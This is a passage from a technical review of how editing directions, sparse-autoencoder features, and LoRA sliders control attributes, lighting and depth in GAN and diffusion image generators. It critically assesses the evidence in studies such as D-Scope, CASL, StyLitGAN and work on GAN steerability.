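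Even so, the LoRA's particular change to the weights did not exist before training. The model already had a difference between two predictions, which it computes anew for each picture and step, and the LoRA replaces this with one fixed change. Other changes to the weights might have the same effect.

Sliders trained on picture pairs are harder to judge because the pictures add new information. People also use LoRAs to teach models new subjects and styles, so a working slider for eye size or a StyleGAN channel doesn't prove that the diffusion model already had such a direction. SliderSpace lies between the two cases because its components come from pictures that the model generated, but CLIP guides the training. The loss also doesn't depend on how far a slider moves the picture, so a slider could push it beyond anything in the original sample.

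ELROND and Attribute Token Arithmetic leave the weights unchanged, so their edits can only use what the model has already learned. Yang and colleagues found such a limit when they tried to apply "cat" to a woman and did not get cat-like styling. They also used a vision-language model to score how well edits made the intended change. The plain difference between token embeddings scored 5.05 and their learned direction scored 5.37, which suggests that most of the control was available before any optimisation.

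Two experiments would help settle the question for picture pairs. The first is to search the frozen model for a fixed shift in the embedding or activations that reproduces the slider's effect on new pictures. Finding such a shift would show that the model already had a usable direction. The second is to train a slider on an invented change that the model cannot have seen, such as an arbitrary symbol on the left cheek. If the model learned this change from as few pairs as it needs for eye size, and applied it equally well to new faces, success with eye size would not be evidence of an existing direction.

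## Do sparse autoencoders find cleaner controls inside diffusion models?

Sparse autoencoders often find features in a diffusion model that people can name, and adding such a feature to the activations often changes the picture as its name suggests. The evidence for both findings is good, but it doesn't establish that whole sets of features can be named, and the effect of adding a feature can depend on the prompt. There is weak evidence that adding a feature leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

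### Why a layer can hold more concepts than channels

Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) describes this as the idea that a network encodes far more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time.

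Suppose a layer has two channels but has to represent three concepts. It could place their directions 120° apart:

- hat: (1, 0)
- beard: (−0.5, 0.87)
- snow: (−0.5, −0.87)

A picture with only a hat, at strength 2, gives the activations (2, 0). The dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so discarding negative values leaves only the hat. A hat and a beard, each at strength 1, give (0.5, 0.87) and dot products of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Discarding the negative value leaves the right two concepts, but at half their strength. With all three concepts at strength 1, the activations are (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur together. A layer with a thousand channels can hold many nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere with each other much less.

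The first channel in this example responds to all three concepts, so a search through single channels, like the one for GAN units, would not find one that responds to only one concept. PCA would not help either, because it can return only two directions here, and they must be perpendicular.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the larger set of directions. In the notation of Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, slightly simplified, it takes a vector h of d activations and computes

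- encoder: s = σ(W_enc(h − b) + c)
- decoder: h′ = W_dec s + b

The vector s has n numbers, with n usually several times d, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b and c to minimise

‖h − h′‖² + λ‖s‖₁

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the absolute values in s, which favours explanations that use few features. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) point out that this penalty makes training difficult, and they use TopK, a common alternative that keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero.

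If f_i is the ith column of W_dec, the decoder's output is

h′ = b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_n f_n

Raising s_i by α adds αf_i to the reconstruction, so each decoder column is a candidate direction for the edit h + αf_i. It is only a candidate because the loss doesn't measure how f_i affects the rest of the network or whether a person could name the result. The encoder determines when a feature is active, but the edit adds the decoder column, so a feature could be active on hats even if adding its column doesn't produce a hat.

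### Can people tell what a feature means?

The largest model in these studies is FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on its one-step version, FLUX.1 Schnell, mostly at layer 18, about halfway through the model's parameters. At first, more than 99% of the features were "dead", or almost never active. Most of the variance in the activations lay along a few dozen directions, and the features had concentrated there. Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the activations to give every principal component the same variance, which brought the share of dead features below 30%.

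They used a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to test how readable the features of a 64,000-feature autoencoder were. They gave the model pictures in which a feature was most active, with the active areas painted blue, and had it generate an explanation. The model then classified single pictures by whether they fitted the explanation. The sparse features generally scored higher than the network's own neurons, although a few neurons scored exceptionally well.

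A simpler method, which uses stored activations as its dictionary instead of learning one, scored about as well as the autoencoder. But when Shabalin and colleagues looked at the features, they found a difference that the score does not measure: the simpler method's features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's stood for concrete objects such as hats and faces. The test also relied on each feature's strongest examples, which can be misleading, as they were for one of the GAN units.

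In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 autoencoders on two smaller diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the sparsity rule, and how they prepared the activations. Each autoencoder had 18,432 features for 1,152 channels. One reproduced 99.97% of the variance in its layer while using only 1.5% of its features, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder uses many of its features. In every comparison, starting the offset b at the average activation instead of zero increased the share of features in use.

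A single feature can be very informative. Xu and colleagues used labelled pictures to choose one SANA-Sprint feature associated with nudity, then tested it on 118 new pictures. Its AUROC was 0.980, meaning that a randomly chosen picture with nudity would activate it more strongly than a randomly chosen picture without nudity about 98% of the time. Because they picked the feature for this purpose, the result doesn't show how informative features usually are.

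### Switching features on and off

Surkov and colleagues tested the causal effects of sparse autoencoder features in SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Eleven transformer blocks in its U-Net receive information from the prompt, and the researchers studied the four with the largest effect on the picture. For each block, they trained an autoencoder on the block's update, which is its output minus its input. The training data for each block contained 384 million vectors from 1.5 million prompts. The main autoencoders had 5,120 features each, with up to 160 active at a location.

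To switch on feature i, they change the update Δ at each location p:

Δ′_p = Δ_p + A_p f_i

The map A sets where and how strongly to add the feature, so a user can paint it onto part of the picture, much as in the GAN painting program.

To measure the effect, Surkov and colleagues generate two pictures from the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". A segmentation network finds the two animals. The researchers then regenerate one picture while subtracting some of its animal's features and adding features from the other animal. They compare the result with the original picture using LPIPS and with the other prompt using CLIP.

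They tested this on 296 pairs across nine categories of edit, after discarding pairs with wrong segmentation or without the intended difference. Sparse features allowed finer transfers than either the blocks' own neurons or the whole update from the other picture. One block worked best for adding, removing or changing objects, and another for changing colour, background or style. A third appeared to control composition, based on the researchers' visual inspection.

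This is good evidence that the features influence the picture, but weaker evidence about any single feature, because the test moves features in sets, often large ones. The test also requires a finished picture of the desired result to choose the features from.

The features also worked in SDXL itself, which takes many denoising steps, although the autoencoders had seen only one-step generations. SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

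ε = ε_without + g(ε_with − ε_without)

If a feature shifts both predictions by δ, the difference between them stays the same and the final prediction moves by only δ. Surkov and colleagues instead add the feature in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the other. To a first approximation, the final prediction then moves by −δ + 2gδ, or 9δ when g is 5. Asyrp's asymmetric editing solved a similar problem, in which two changes cancel.

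The effect of adding a feature depends more on the starting picture than the idea of a fixed direction suggests. In FLUX, Shabalin and colleagues found that an anime feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. Adding them during all seven denoising steps caused visible errors, so the paper's examples add them only during the first five.

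Xu and colleagues tried to suppress ten artistic styles by choosing one feature for each style and reversing its sign wherever it was strongly active. In SANA-Sprint, a classifier then failed to recognise the target style in 53.8% of pictures, compared with 3.5% when they reversed a different style's feature as a control. For Nitro, the figures were 44.0% and 1.2%. The classifier still recognised the other nine styles in about 95% or more of pictures.

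The results behind these averages vary widely by style and model. In SANA-Sprint, the intervention suppressed Mosaic in 100% of pictures and Neon Lines in only 2.5%, while in Nitro it suppressed Mosaic in 32.5% and Neon Lines in 90%. Xu and colleagues chose the best of 15 autoencoders for each model using the same pictures on which they report results, so the averages are probably somewhat optimistic.

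### Features that change over the denoising steps

A diffusion model's activations change as the picture takes shape, and researchers have handled this in different ways. Surkov and colleagues reuse a dictionary from one step at other steps. Tinaz and colleagues train a separate autoencoder at each step they study, then match the features, using object detection and segmentation to link them to objects. They report that interventions can change composition in early steps and style in middle steps, but only fine texture in late steps. The same feature may therefore have different effects at different steps.

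Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, train one autoencoder on the whole sequence. They record activations a₀ to a₅ at six points during generation in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Neighbouring activations are so similar that an ordinary autoencoder would spend many features on content that simply carries over. To prevent this, Yeung and colleagues predict each activation from the one before it and keep only the error:

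r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

The autoencoder's input is then a₀ followed by r₁ to r₅. Suppose a hat enters the activations at a₂ and stays through a₅. The subtraction leaves the hat mainly in r₂, because the hat at a₂ already predicts the hat at a₃. Otherwise, a hat feature would have to represent it at all four points.

Of the new autoencoder's 3,840 features, 59% had at least three fifths of their change in one of the five transitions, compared with 37% for an autoencoder trained on the raw sequence. These figures use plain differences between activations, so the fitted predictions don't bias the comparison towards the new method. The new autoencoder reconstructed the raw activations less well, explaining 47% of their variance instead of 58%. Yeung and colleagues also changed the prompt partway through generation, and found that they could use the features whose values changed most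 to tell when the switch had happened. They report no loss in steering. But a feature tied to one moment may still change several attributes at that moment.

### CASL: choosing a feature for each attribute

*CASL* addresses side effects more directly. Its autoencoder expands the 512 bottleneck channels of a small U-Net into 65,536 features z, though the settings in the supplement would give only 16,384. The method then learns a matrix W_Δ for each attribute, such as smiling, which turns the features into a shift in h-space:

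Δh = W_Δ z + b_Δ

Training uses text descriptions and a CLIP loss, as in Asyrp. For the main tests, CASL keeps only the feature i with the largest weights, and the edit becomes

Δh = α z_i w_i

Here w_i is the ith column of W_Δ, not of the decoder. This vector is trained with CLIP to produce a smile, and the sparse feature determines where and how strongly to add it. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder found a direction for smiling.

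The results come with a new score, the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR):

EPR = average |change in target score| / average |change in other scores|

The scores are a classifier's logits, and the average in the denominator covers all the other labeled attributes. If an edit changes the smiling score by 2.0 and the others by 0.5 on average, its EPR is 4. Unlike Attribute Dependency, EPR does not hold the target change constant or scale each attribute by its usual variation. It also uses absolute values, so removing a smile scores the same as adding one.

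With a ResNet18 classifier and 32 faces per attribute, CASL had the highest EPR on all five attributes. Its lead was clear for smiling, but for a big nose, youth, beards and blond hair it was less than 0.14, while scores varied by 0.6 or more between pictures. The ranking also depends on the classifier. These are the scores for smiling, including SwiftEdit, a fast text-guided editor:

| Classifier | Asyrp | SwiftEdit | CASL |
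|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.49 | 4.52 | 3.24 |
| VGG16 | 3.74 | 4.68 | 3.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 2.37 |

CASL ranks first with only one of the four classifiers. With VGG16, photographs that were only inverted and reconstructed, with no edit, scored 0.907 for a big nose, while CASL's edits scored 0.902. According to the supplement, EPR is suitable only for comparisons that use a fixed classifier, but even then the winning method depends on which classifier is chosen.

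Other measurements show side effects. According to a face recognition network, similarity to the original person was 0.94 after plain reconstruction but 0.57 after CASL's smile edit, which was still far better than Asyrp's 0.24. The researchers chose the edit strength for each attribute by looking at validation images, which could favour clean-looking edits.

A further test compared predicting an attribute with editing it. The single best feature predicted smiling with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best 16 together reached 99%. But editing several features at once lowered the EPR. Information about smiling is evidently spread over many features, some of which also affect other attributes.

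### D-Scope: better retrieval, but not always a better-preserved picture

With thousands of unnamed features, someone who wants a red dress needs a way to find the right one. Xu and colleagues collect the 64 image patches that activate each feature most strongly, each from a different picture. They convert the patches into vectors with SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, and take a weighted average for each feature. They then look for the feature whose average is closest to one of these:

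- direct retrieval: text("red dress")
- contrastive retrieval: text("red dress") − text("dress")

Direct retrieval may return a feature for dresses in general, while the subtraction puts more weight on the colour. Xu and colleagues add the chosen feature's decoder column at every denoising step, but only where the dress is.

They tested this on 1,000 cases, made up of 100 changes of colour, material, pattern, appearance or shape, each in ten contexts. The target gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the request, multiplied by 1,000. LPIPS measures how much the picture changed outside that region. The SANA teacher in the table is a slower model that reuses the SANA-Sprint autoencoders.

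| Model | Target gain, direct | Target gain, contrastive | Autoencoders for which contrastive retrieval changed the outside less |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 8 of 15 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 14 of 15 |
| SANA teacher | 19.8 | 28.4 | 0 of 15 |

Contrastive retrieval produced a larger target gain in all 45 comparisons, but in the SANA teacher it always changed more of the surroundings. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the patches show what activates a feature, whereas side effects depend on what its decoder column adds.

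They also compared single features with an ordinary dense direction, which is the difference between the dress region's average activations in the original picture and in one generated from the desired prompt. With the best autoencoder for each model, one sparse feature achieved 78% to 86% of the dense direction's target gain, an impressive result for a method that doesn't use the desired picture. But in both SANA models, the dense direction also changed the surroundings less than contrastive retrieval did with any of the 15 autoencoders. In Nitro, the sparse features changed the surroundings less, but they also produced a smaller target gain. So sparse features were easier to find in advance, but they weren't consistently cleaner than the dense direction.

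The way the strength is chosen makes all these gains hard to interpret. For each case, Xu and colleagues try ten strengths, keep the one with the highest SigLIP 2 score, and report that score. If the ten results were independent random changes averaging zero, the best would still be about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Results at neighbouring strengths are related, so the actual bias should be smaller, but without a random feature tested at the same ten strengths, we can't tell how large it is. SigLIP 2 is also used to choose the feature, so its errors can affect every stage. The comparison between direct and contrastive retrieval is more reliable than the absolute gains, because both get the same number of tries.

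Choosing the strength this way also makes side effects hard to judge, because it considers them only to break ties. In one example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 did not increase the target gain but nearly doubled the change outside the region. A user might accept a slightly weaker edit if it left the background alone. Choosing strengths on separate cases would remove the bias in the gains, and comparing methods at the same target gain would show which one changes the surroundings least. Measuring change outside the region would still miss unwanted changes within it, such as a dress that becomes shorter as it turns red.

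## Are lighting and depth represented separately from the objects in a scene?

In GANs trained on pictures of rooms, a fixed shift in the latent code can change the lighting while the furniture appears to stay in place. Another shift can turn the picture into a depth map. Researchers have also read depth from the activations of a diffusion model. It is less certain how well these shifts preserve the objects, because most checks rely on example pictures or other networks.

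Lighting is a demanding test for a control. Light from different sources adds up, so before a camera clips bright areas or adjusts its exposure,

picture with the lamp on = picture with the lamp off + light from the lamp

The last term covers the lamp itself, the glow on the wall, reflections in a mirror and light that weakens shadows elsewhere in the room. A convincing lamp control therefore has to change pixels almost everywhere without moving or repainting anything in the scene. This also makes side effects hard to score, because measuring all change outside the lamp would penalise the correct glow on the wall.

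### Which layers control layout, objects and lighting?

In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) searched for directions in StyleGANs trained on scenes. They generated 500,000 pictures and used existing networks to score the layout, the type of room and 102 attributes such as "indoor lighting". For each property, they fitted a flat boundary between the 2,000 highest- and 2,000 lowest-scoring latent codes, much as InterFaceGAN does.

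A boundary alone turned out to mean little. In a bedroom generator, even the boundary for "railroad" classified 72.3% of the codes correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore moved 1,000 codes along each boundary's normal n and scored the new pictures with the classifier F:

Δs = average of max(F(G(z + 2n)) − F(G(z)), 0)

Wood and indoor lighting scored high, while properties that hold for every bedroom, such as being an enclosed area, scored low. The formula counts only increases, so it misses properties that an edit reduces, and random fluctuations in the classifier can't cancel out.

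They then applied the edits to only some of the 14 layers of a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. Twenty people chose the layers that worked best for each kind of edit:

| Kind of edit | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–5 | Layers 6–11 | Layers 12–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Objects | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Attributes, including lighting | 0% | 5% | 85% | 5% |
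| Colour scheme | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

Applying the indoor-lighting direction at all layers changed the objects in the room as well as the lighting. Applying it only at layers 6 to 11 changed the lighting and seemed to leave the objects unchanged. Yang and colleagues judged this from example pictures and did not measure whether the furniture moved.

Editing only layers 0 and 1 changed the layout whichever direction was used, including the lighting direction. Much of the separation therefore comes from the choice of layers rather than the direction itself. Different kinds of light were also entangled, since the indoor-lighting direction changed the score for natural lighting too.

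### Gloss, shape and light in images with known properties

These results depend on classifiers, which make mistakes. Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) avoided this problem in *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* by making their own training images. They combined 20 shapes, four illuminations, seven gloss levels, six colours and three painting styles into 10,080 images with known properties. They trained a StyleGAN2 on the images without labels, then used an encoder to find each image's W+ code, which has one vector for each of 16 layers.

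For each layer, they measured how much its vector X reveals about a property Y when the other properties Z are already known:

I(X; Y | Z) − average of I(X; shuffled Y | Z)

Here I again denotes mutual information. Shuffling the labels destroys any real connection, so the second term estimates how much information would appear by chance.

Gloss was concentrated in layer 6, painting style in layer 8 and colour in layers 9 to 15. Shape and illumination shared layers 0 to 5, whereas in rooms, layout and lighting were in different layers. The two studies may be measuring different things. Illumination here includes the direction of the light on a single object, which determines where shadows fall on its surface, while "indoor lighting" in a bedroom may have more to do with brightness and warmth. Shape and illumination could also have separate directions within the same layers, which the information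 score would not detect.

A linear model that used only layer 6 ranked held-out images almost perfectly by gloss (a rank correlation of 0.97). When a model used all the layers, scrambling layer 6 worsened its predictions more than scrambling any other layer. These tests show which layers can be used to predict gloss. In example images, shifting the codes in the middle layers changed the gloss and painting style.

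The result depended on how the images were prepared. In an existing dataset, artists painted a separate sphere for each gloss level, so the brushstrokes differed along with the gloss. A model trained on it showed early signs of grouping images by brushstroke, so Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues rebuilt the images to give every gloss level in a style the same strokes.

They also connected the middle layers of W+ to SDXL and asked 21 people to arrange sets of five images from matte to glossy. Participants put 79% of this method's images in the correct position, compared with 66% for GPT Image 1.5 and 48% for Concept Sliders. This tests whether gloss increases predictably, but not whether the shape stays the same.

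### One style channel that switches lamps on

Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*, found a lamp control in a StyleGAN2 for bedrooms using a single marked picture. They chose a generated bedroom in which a lamp lit part of a wall, and marked the patch of reflected light instead of the lamp itself. They then set each of 5,120 style channels to zero in turn and ranked the channels by

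Σ |x − x′| · T

where x and x′ are the pictures before and after, and T is 1 inside the marked patch and 0 elsewhere. The top five channels affected different aspects of the light, such as its angle, its colour temperature and the size of the lampshade. Cui and colleagues used the highest-ranked one, which changed how light spread through the room. The ranking ignores everything outside the patch, so it would not reject a channel that also moved the bed. That other objects stayed the same is a judgement from example pictures.

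A style channel normally scales a whole feature map, so this one brightened every lamp. To select one lamp, Cui and colleagues gave the channel a different value at each location:

S = S_new · M + S_original · (1 − M)

The mask M is 1 near the chosen lamp and fades to 0 farther away. In the example, the left lamp became brighter and the right one did not change. Lowering the channel worked less well than raising it, and often put an unrealistic dark patch over the lamp.

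To relight real photographs, they trained a separate image-to-image network on pairs of generated bedrooms that differed only in this channel. For half of the pairs, they used the brighter picture as the input and the ordinary one as the target, which taught the network to turn lamps off more realistically.

Cui and colleagues tested the network on real rooms, photographed from a tripod with different lights on. Each of 206 photographs had a matching one with all the lights on, so both moved objects and wrong lighting would count as errors. The mean squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.115 and 0.153 for two methods that first convert the photograph into a StyleGAN code. But the conversion often distorted the room or removed its lamps, so the comparison is weak evidence about the channel itself. Cui and colleagues also chose the best of three brightness levels for each photograph and did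 not report the error of the unedited photograph, so the results don't show how much the relighting helped.

The network could adjust traffic lights and fire, although it had trained only on pictures of bedrooms. It lit up a cat in one photograph, and in another it missed a large unlit lamp that looked unlike those in its training pictures.

### Searching for new light on the same surfaces

Bhattad and Forsyth (2022), in *StyLitGAN*, searched for many kinds of lighting at once. They used a separate network to split each generated picture into three maps:

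picture = albedo × shading + gloss

Albedo is a surface's own colour, and shading is how much light falls on it. A white wall in shadow and a grey wall in bright light can produce the same pixels, even though their albedo differs. The search was for 16 fixed directions in W+ that would leave the albedo map unchanged and make the shading maps as different from one another as possible. Another network had to identify which direction had produced each picture, as in Voynov and Babenko's method.

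Bhattad and Forsyth got the best results when they split the image so that fine edges went into the albedo map, which the search holds fixed. The search rewards changes in shading, so it would also reward moving objects' fine edges if the shading map contained them.

To check the surfaces, they compared 8 × 8 pixel patches at 100 points before and after each edit. Their distance allows the brightness to vary smoothly across a patch:

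distance = 1 − highest cosine similarity after adjusting the brightness

A patch that becomes twice as bright has a distance of 0. If an object moves, different surfaces appear in the patch and the distance should rise, so the distance is also an indirect check on geometry. But the calculation assumes that the colour of the light stays the same, so light from a warm lamp could count as a change in the wall's paint. Bhattad and Forsyth used this score to select the final 16 directions from a pool of 160, so it isn't an independent test of them.

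In the example bedrooms, two directions tended to switch on bedside lamps, and another strengthened the light from the window. Swapping albedo and shading in the search gave directions that recoloured surfaces under the same light. Bhattad and Forsyth acknowledge very small local changes in geometry, and their method cannot target a particular lamp.

Adding relit pictures raised the FID from 5.01 to 14.23 for bedrooms and from 5.02 to 37.87 for faces. The StyLitGAN paper takes this as strong evidence that the method can produce all the pictures the original generator can, and more. But damaged pictures would also raise the FID. The paper notes that FID doesn't measure realism, which it judges only by eye. *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024), which trained a relighting model on StyLitGAN's pictures, reports only visual results for them and says that quantitative tests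 on generated images would be of "dubious value".

### An offset that turns a picture into its depth map

Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, found that adding a fixed offset to the W+ code of a bedroom made the generator produce a depth map of that bedroom instead of a photograph. Other offsets produced maps of albedo, shading, surface normals (the direction each surface faces), or a single type of object.

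An existing depth predictor first produced depth maps for about 2,000 generated pictures. The offset d was then adjusted until the generator's output, G(w + d), matched those maps as closely as possible. This took less than two minutes, and 200 pictures were often enough. The generator's weights did not change, and it had not been trained on any depth maps.

Generated rooms have no true depth, so Bhattad and colleagues compared the results with predictions from ZoeDepth, which they had also used to fit StyleGAN's depth offset. The average error was 0.102 for StyleGAN and between 0.124 and 0.139 for four other predictors. StyleGAN's lower error doesn't show that it estimates depth more accurately, because the fitted offset would reproduce some of ZoeDepth's mistakes. For surface normals, StyleGAN did worse than the alternatives (0.083 against about 0.050), even though Bhattad and colleagues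 had fitted its normals offset to the reference maps too.

The albedo and shading offsets came from separate searches, yet in the paper's examples, multiplying the two maps reproduced the original picture more closely than multiplying the reference network's maps did. This is harder to attribute to the fitting than the other results.

As a control, they looked for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of a picture, and didn't find one. But a convolutional generator would have trouble moving everything across the picture anyway. Looking for an offset that produces a photographic negative would be more informative, because a negative keeps everything in place but doesn't describe a surface.

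They then combined the depth offset with StyLitGAN's lighting directions:

depth map of the relit room = G(w + d_light + d_depth)

If lighting and depth are separate, relighting a scene should not change its depth map. StyleGAN's maps changed much less than those of the other predictors. Bhattad and colleagues measured this for surface normals and showed example pictures for the rest. They conclude that the new light caused errors in the other predictors' maps. The relighting may instead have slightly changed the room, in which case those predictors were correct to produce different maps. The offsets did not work reliably on codes fitted to real photographs.

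### Reading depth early in a diffusion model

A linear probe is another way to look for depth. It computes a weighted sum of the activations h at each location:

predicted depth = wᵀh + b

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), by Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, reports that linear probes can recover depth and the foreground from a latent diffusion model early in denoising. Unlike the offset in StyleGAN, a probe estimates depth outside the generator and does not affect what it generates.

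A probe can predict depth from a representation even if the model doesn't use that information, so the three researchers also changed the probed representation, and the image changed as a result. The probe's weights w also give a direction to test, since moving the representation h by αw raises the predicted depth by α‖w‖². The intervention is evidence that depth influences the image, but it can't show that depth is represented separately from the objects, because moving a chair farther away should also make it look smaller.

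### Turning lamps on and off in FLUX.1 Kontext

In *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA to turn lamps on and off in FLUX.1 Kontext, a current type of model that edits an existing picture according to an instruction. They used about 320 pairs of interior images, with a lamp off in one and on in the other. Roughly 90% of the pairs were synthetic.

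The model predicts a velocity v, which determines how the noisy picture moves at each step. Golenderov and colleagues run it with the LoRA at strengths +s and −s and take half the difference per unit of strength:

Δ = (v(+s) − v(−s)) / 2s

Δ is the difference between the predictions at +s and −s, divided by 2s. If the LoRA adds sδ to the prediction at +s and subtracts it at −s, the rest of the prediction cancels and Δ = δ. Δ_A is the direction for turning a lamp on, and Δ_B is the direction for turning it off. Besides fitting the LoRA to the training pictures, training keeps ‖Δ_A + Δ_B‖² small, which pushes the two directions to be opposite.

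They first tried to use one LoRA for both tasks, with a negative strength to turn lamps off. It turned lamps on about as well as before, but was much worse at turning them off. They explain that a bright lamp hides details and surface colours, which the model has to reconstruct. Cui and colleagues had a similar problem with negative values of their style channel.

The loss may also have contributed. The LoRA is trained to produce a lit lamp at +s and an unlit one at −s. If it learned this in both tasks, Δ_A and Δ_B would both point towards "on", and the penalty on their sum would discourage this.

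The final system has a separate LoRA for turning lamps off. Its training also compares averages over large areas so that the light changes throughout the room. Some training pairs show no change, so that the model learns not to remove the lamp.

GPT-5.5, a multimodal model, judged the results alongside those of LightLab, a 2025 diffusion method for controlling lights. The last column shows the share of pictures in which a brightness or colour change across the whole scene largely replaced the requested edit.

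| Task and method | Lamp switched (0–2) | Plausible light (1–5) | Scene preserved (1–5) | Whole scene changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, new LoRA | 1.92 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 7.7% |
| On, LightLab | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 30.0% |
| Off, new LoRA | 1.69 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 31.3% |
| Off, LightLab | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 31.3% |

The lamps usually switched, but the scores for plausible light and preservation were close to the minimum, with no method averaging above 1.7 out of 5 on either. If the scores are accurate, all five methods badly damaged the rooms. But scores this low for every method may mean that the judge misapplied the scale.

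The test was also small. Golenderov and colleagues don't state the number of pictures, but the lamp-on averages are consistent with 13 pictures for their method and ten for LightLab, so the two methods may not have edited the same set. The test also had no photographs of the correct result for comparison.

The LoRA did poorly on kinds of lamps that were not in its training pairs, such as chandeliers with candle-shaped bulbs and long fluorescent wall lights. When trained without the additional loss terms, it tended to brighten or darken the lamp without correctly changing the surrounding surfaces, shadows and reflections.

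## How far can a direction be followed, and is the path straight?

Most directions work only over a limited distance. Beyond it, the image either stops changing or degrades, and how far that limit lies depends partly on the variety in the training images. Within it, a straight path is often good enough for a simple edit such as zoom. Recent work on FLUX suggests that a straight path works less well for edits with several stages, such as ageing a face from childhood to old age, but its tests don't show whether the path's curvature or something else explains the difference.

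### Learning a direction for zoom, shift or rotation

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, call a GAN steerable to the extent that moving its latent code reproduces a known edit. An ordinary image program can zoom into a generated picture G(z) or shift it sideways, which gives a target picture, edit(G(z), α). They then look for the vector w that minimises the average, over random codes z and step sizes α, of

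‖G(z + αw) − edit(G(z), α)‖²

This needs no labels. Shifting a picture leaves an empty strip at one side, so the loss excludes that strip and the generator has to fill it in. For zoom, α is the logarithm of the scale factor, so adding the α values for two doublings gives a fourfold zoom.

Most of the experiments used BigGAN, with a single vector for all 1,000 categories, learned from 20,000 random codes. Training covered zooms of up to four times, shifts of up to half the picture, rotations of up to 45° and changes in colour. The generator often filled in newly exposed areas plausibly. When a daisy moved down, sky appeared above it, and when it moved up, grass appeared below.

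### Where the edits stop working

Moving the code along the zoom direction enlarged a Persian cat, but only up to a certain size. Moving it the other way shrank the cat a little, then made the picture unrealistic. No step size made a pizza rotate. Shifts could move the main object's most common position to between 0.3 and 0.7 of the picture's width or height, but FID rose sharply when vertical shifts exceeded 150 pixels. FID also rose when the zoom factor exceeded about eight.

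Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the training photographs limit how far a direction can be followed, since most objects in them are centred and of similar size. The same direction also had different effects on different categories. One colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, and nearly all fire engines in photographs are red.

To test this, they took 100 categories and measured how much properties such as object size varied in the training photographs. They compared this variation with how far the direction could shift each property's average in generated pictures. The zoom direction changed the size of robins little, and robins take up a similar share of most photographs. It changed the size of laptops, which are photographed at many sizes, much more.

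| Correlation between variety and range | Brightness | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight walk | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curved walk | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

All eight correlations are statistically reliable but moderate. Squaring them shows that variety accounts for 8% to 36% of the differences between categories, so other factors must matter too, including the type of generator. For example, a colour direction in StyleGAN's W space produced green faces, although the training set had none.

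An experiment on handwritten digits gives more direct evidence, because it changed the training data. Jahanian and colleagues trained one DCGAN on the ordinary digits and another on digits that they had also zoomed, shifted and rotated. With the first, large steps made the digits patchy and sometimes turned one numeral into another. The second came closer to the target pictures. A third version trained the generator and the direction together, minimising

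‖G(z + αw) − edit(G(z), α)‖² + the usual GAN loss

with a discriminator that compared the steered pictures with edited training images. This came closest of all, since the generator could arrange its latent space to put the edit on a straight line. The gain didn't carry over to CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. There all three versions failed to produce realistic edits, and joint training did worst.

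### Straight and curved walks in a GAN

The curved walk in the table uses a small network f that takes a code and returns a slightly edited one. Applying f repeatedly gives larger edits, and the direction can change at each step. The curved walk took four or five steps to cover the same range as the straight walk.

Jahanian and colleagues conclude that the straight walk is as effective as the curved one. The correlations measure the influence of the training data, not the quality of the edits, so they don't show this. The other results show a trade-off. The straight walk fell short of the requested zoom, but it kept the pictures more realistic than the curved walk, which raised the FID more.

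They also considered a simpler curved walk, z + αF(z), where a network F chooses the direction from the starting code. They prove that this must reduce to a single fixed direction. Two steps of size α should equal one step of 2α, so with z₁ = z + αF(z),

z + 2αF(z) = z₁ + αF(z₁), and therefore F(z) = F(z₁)

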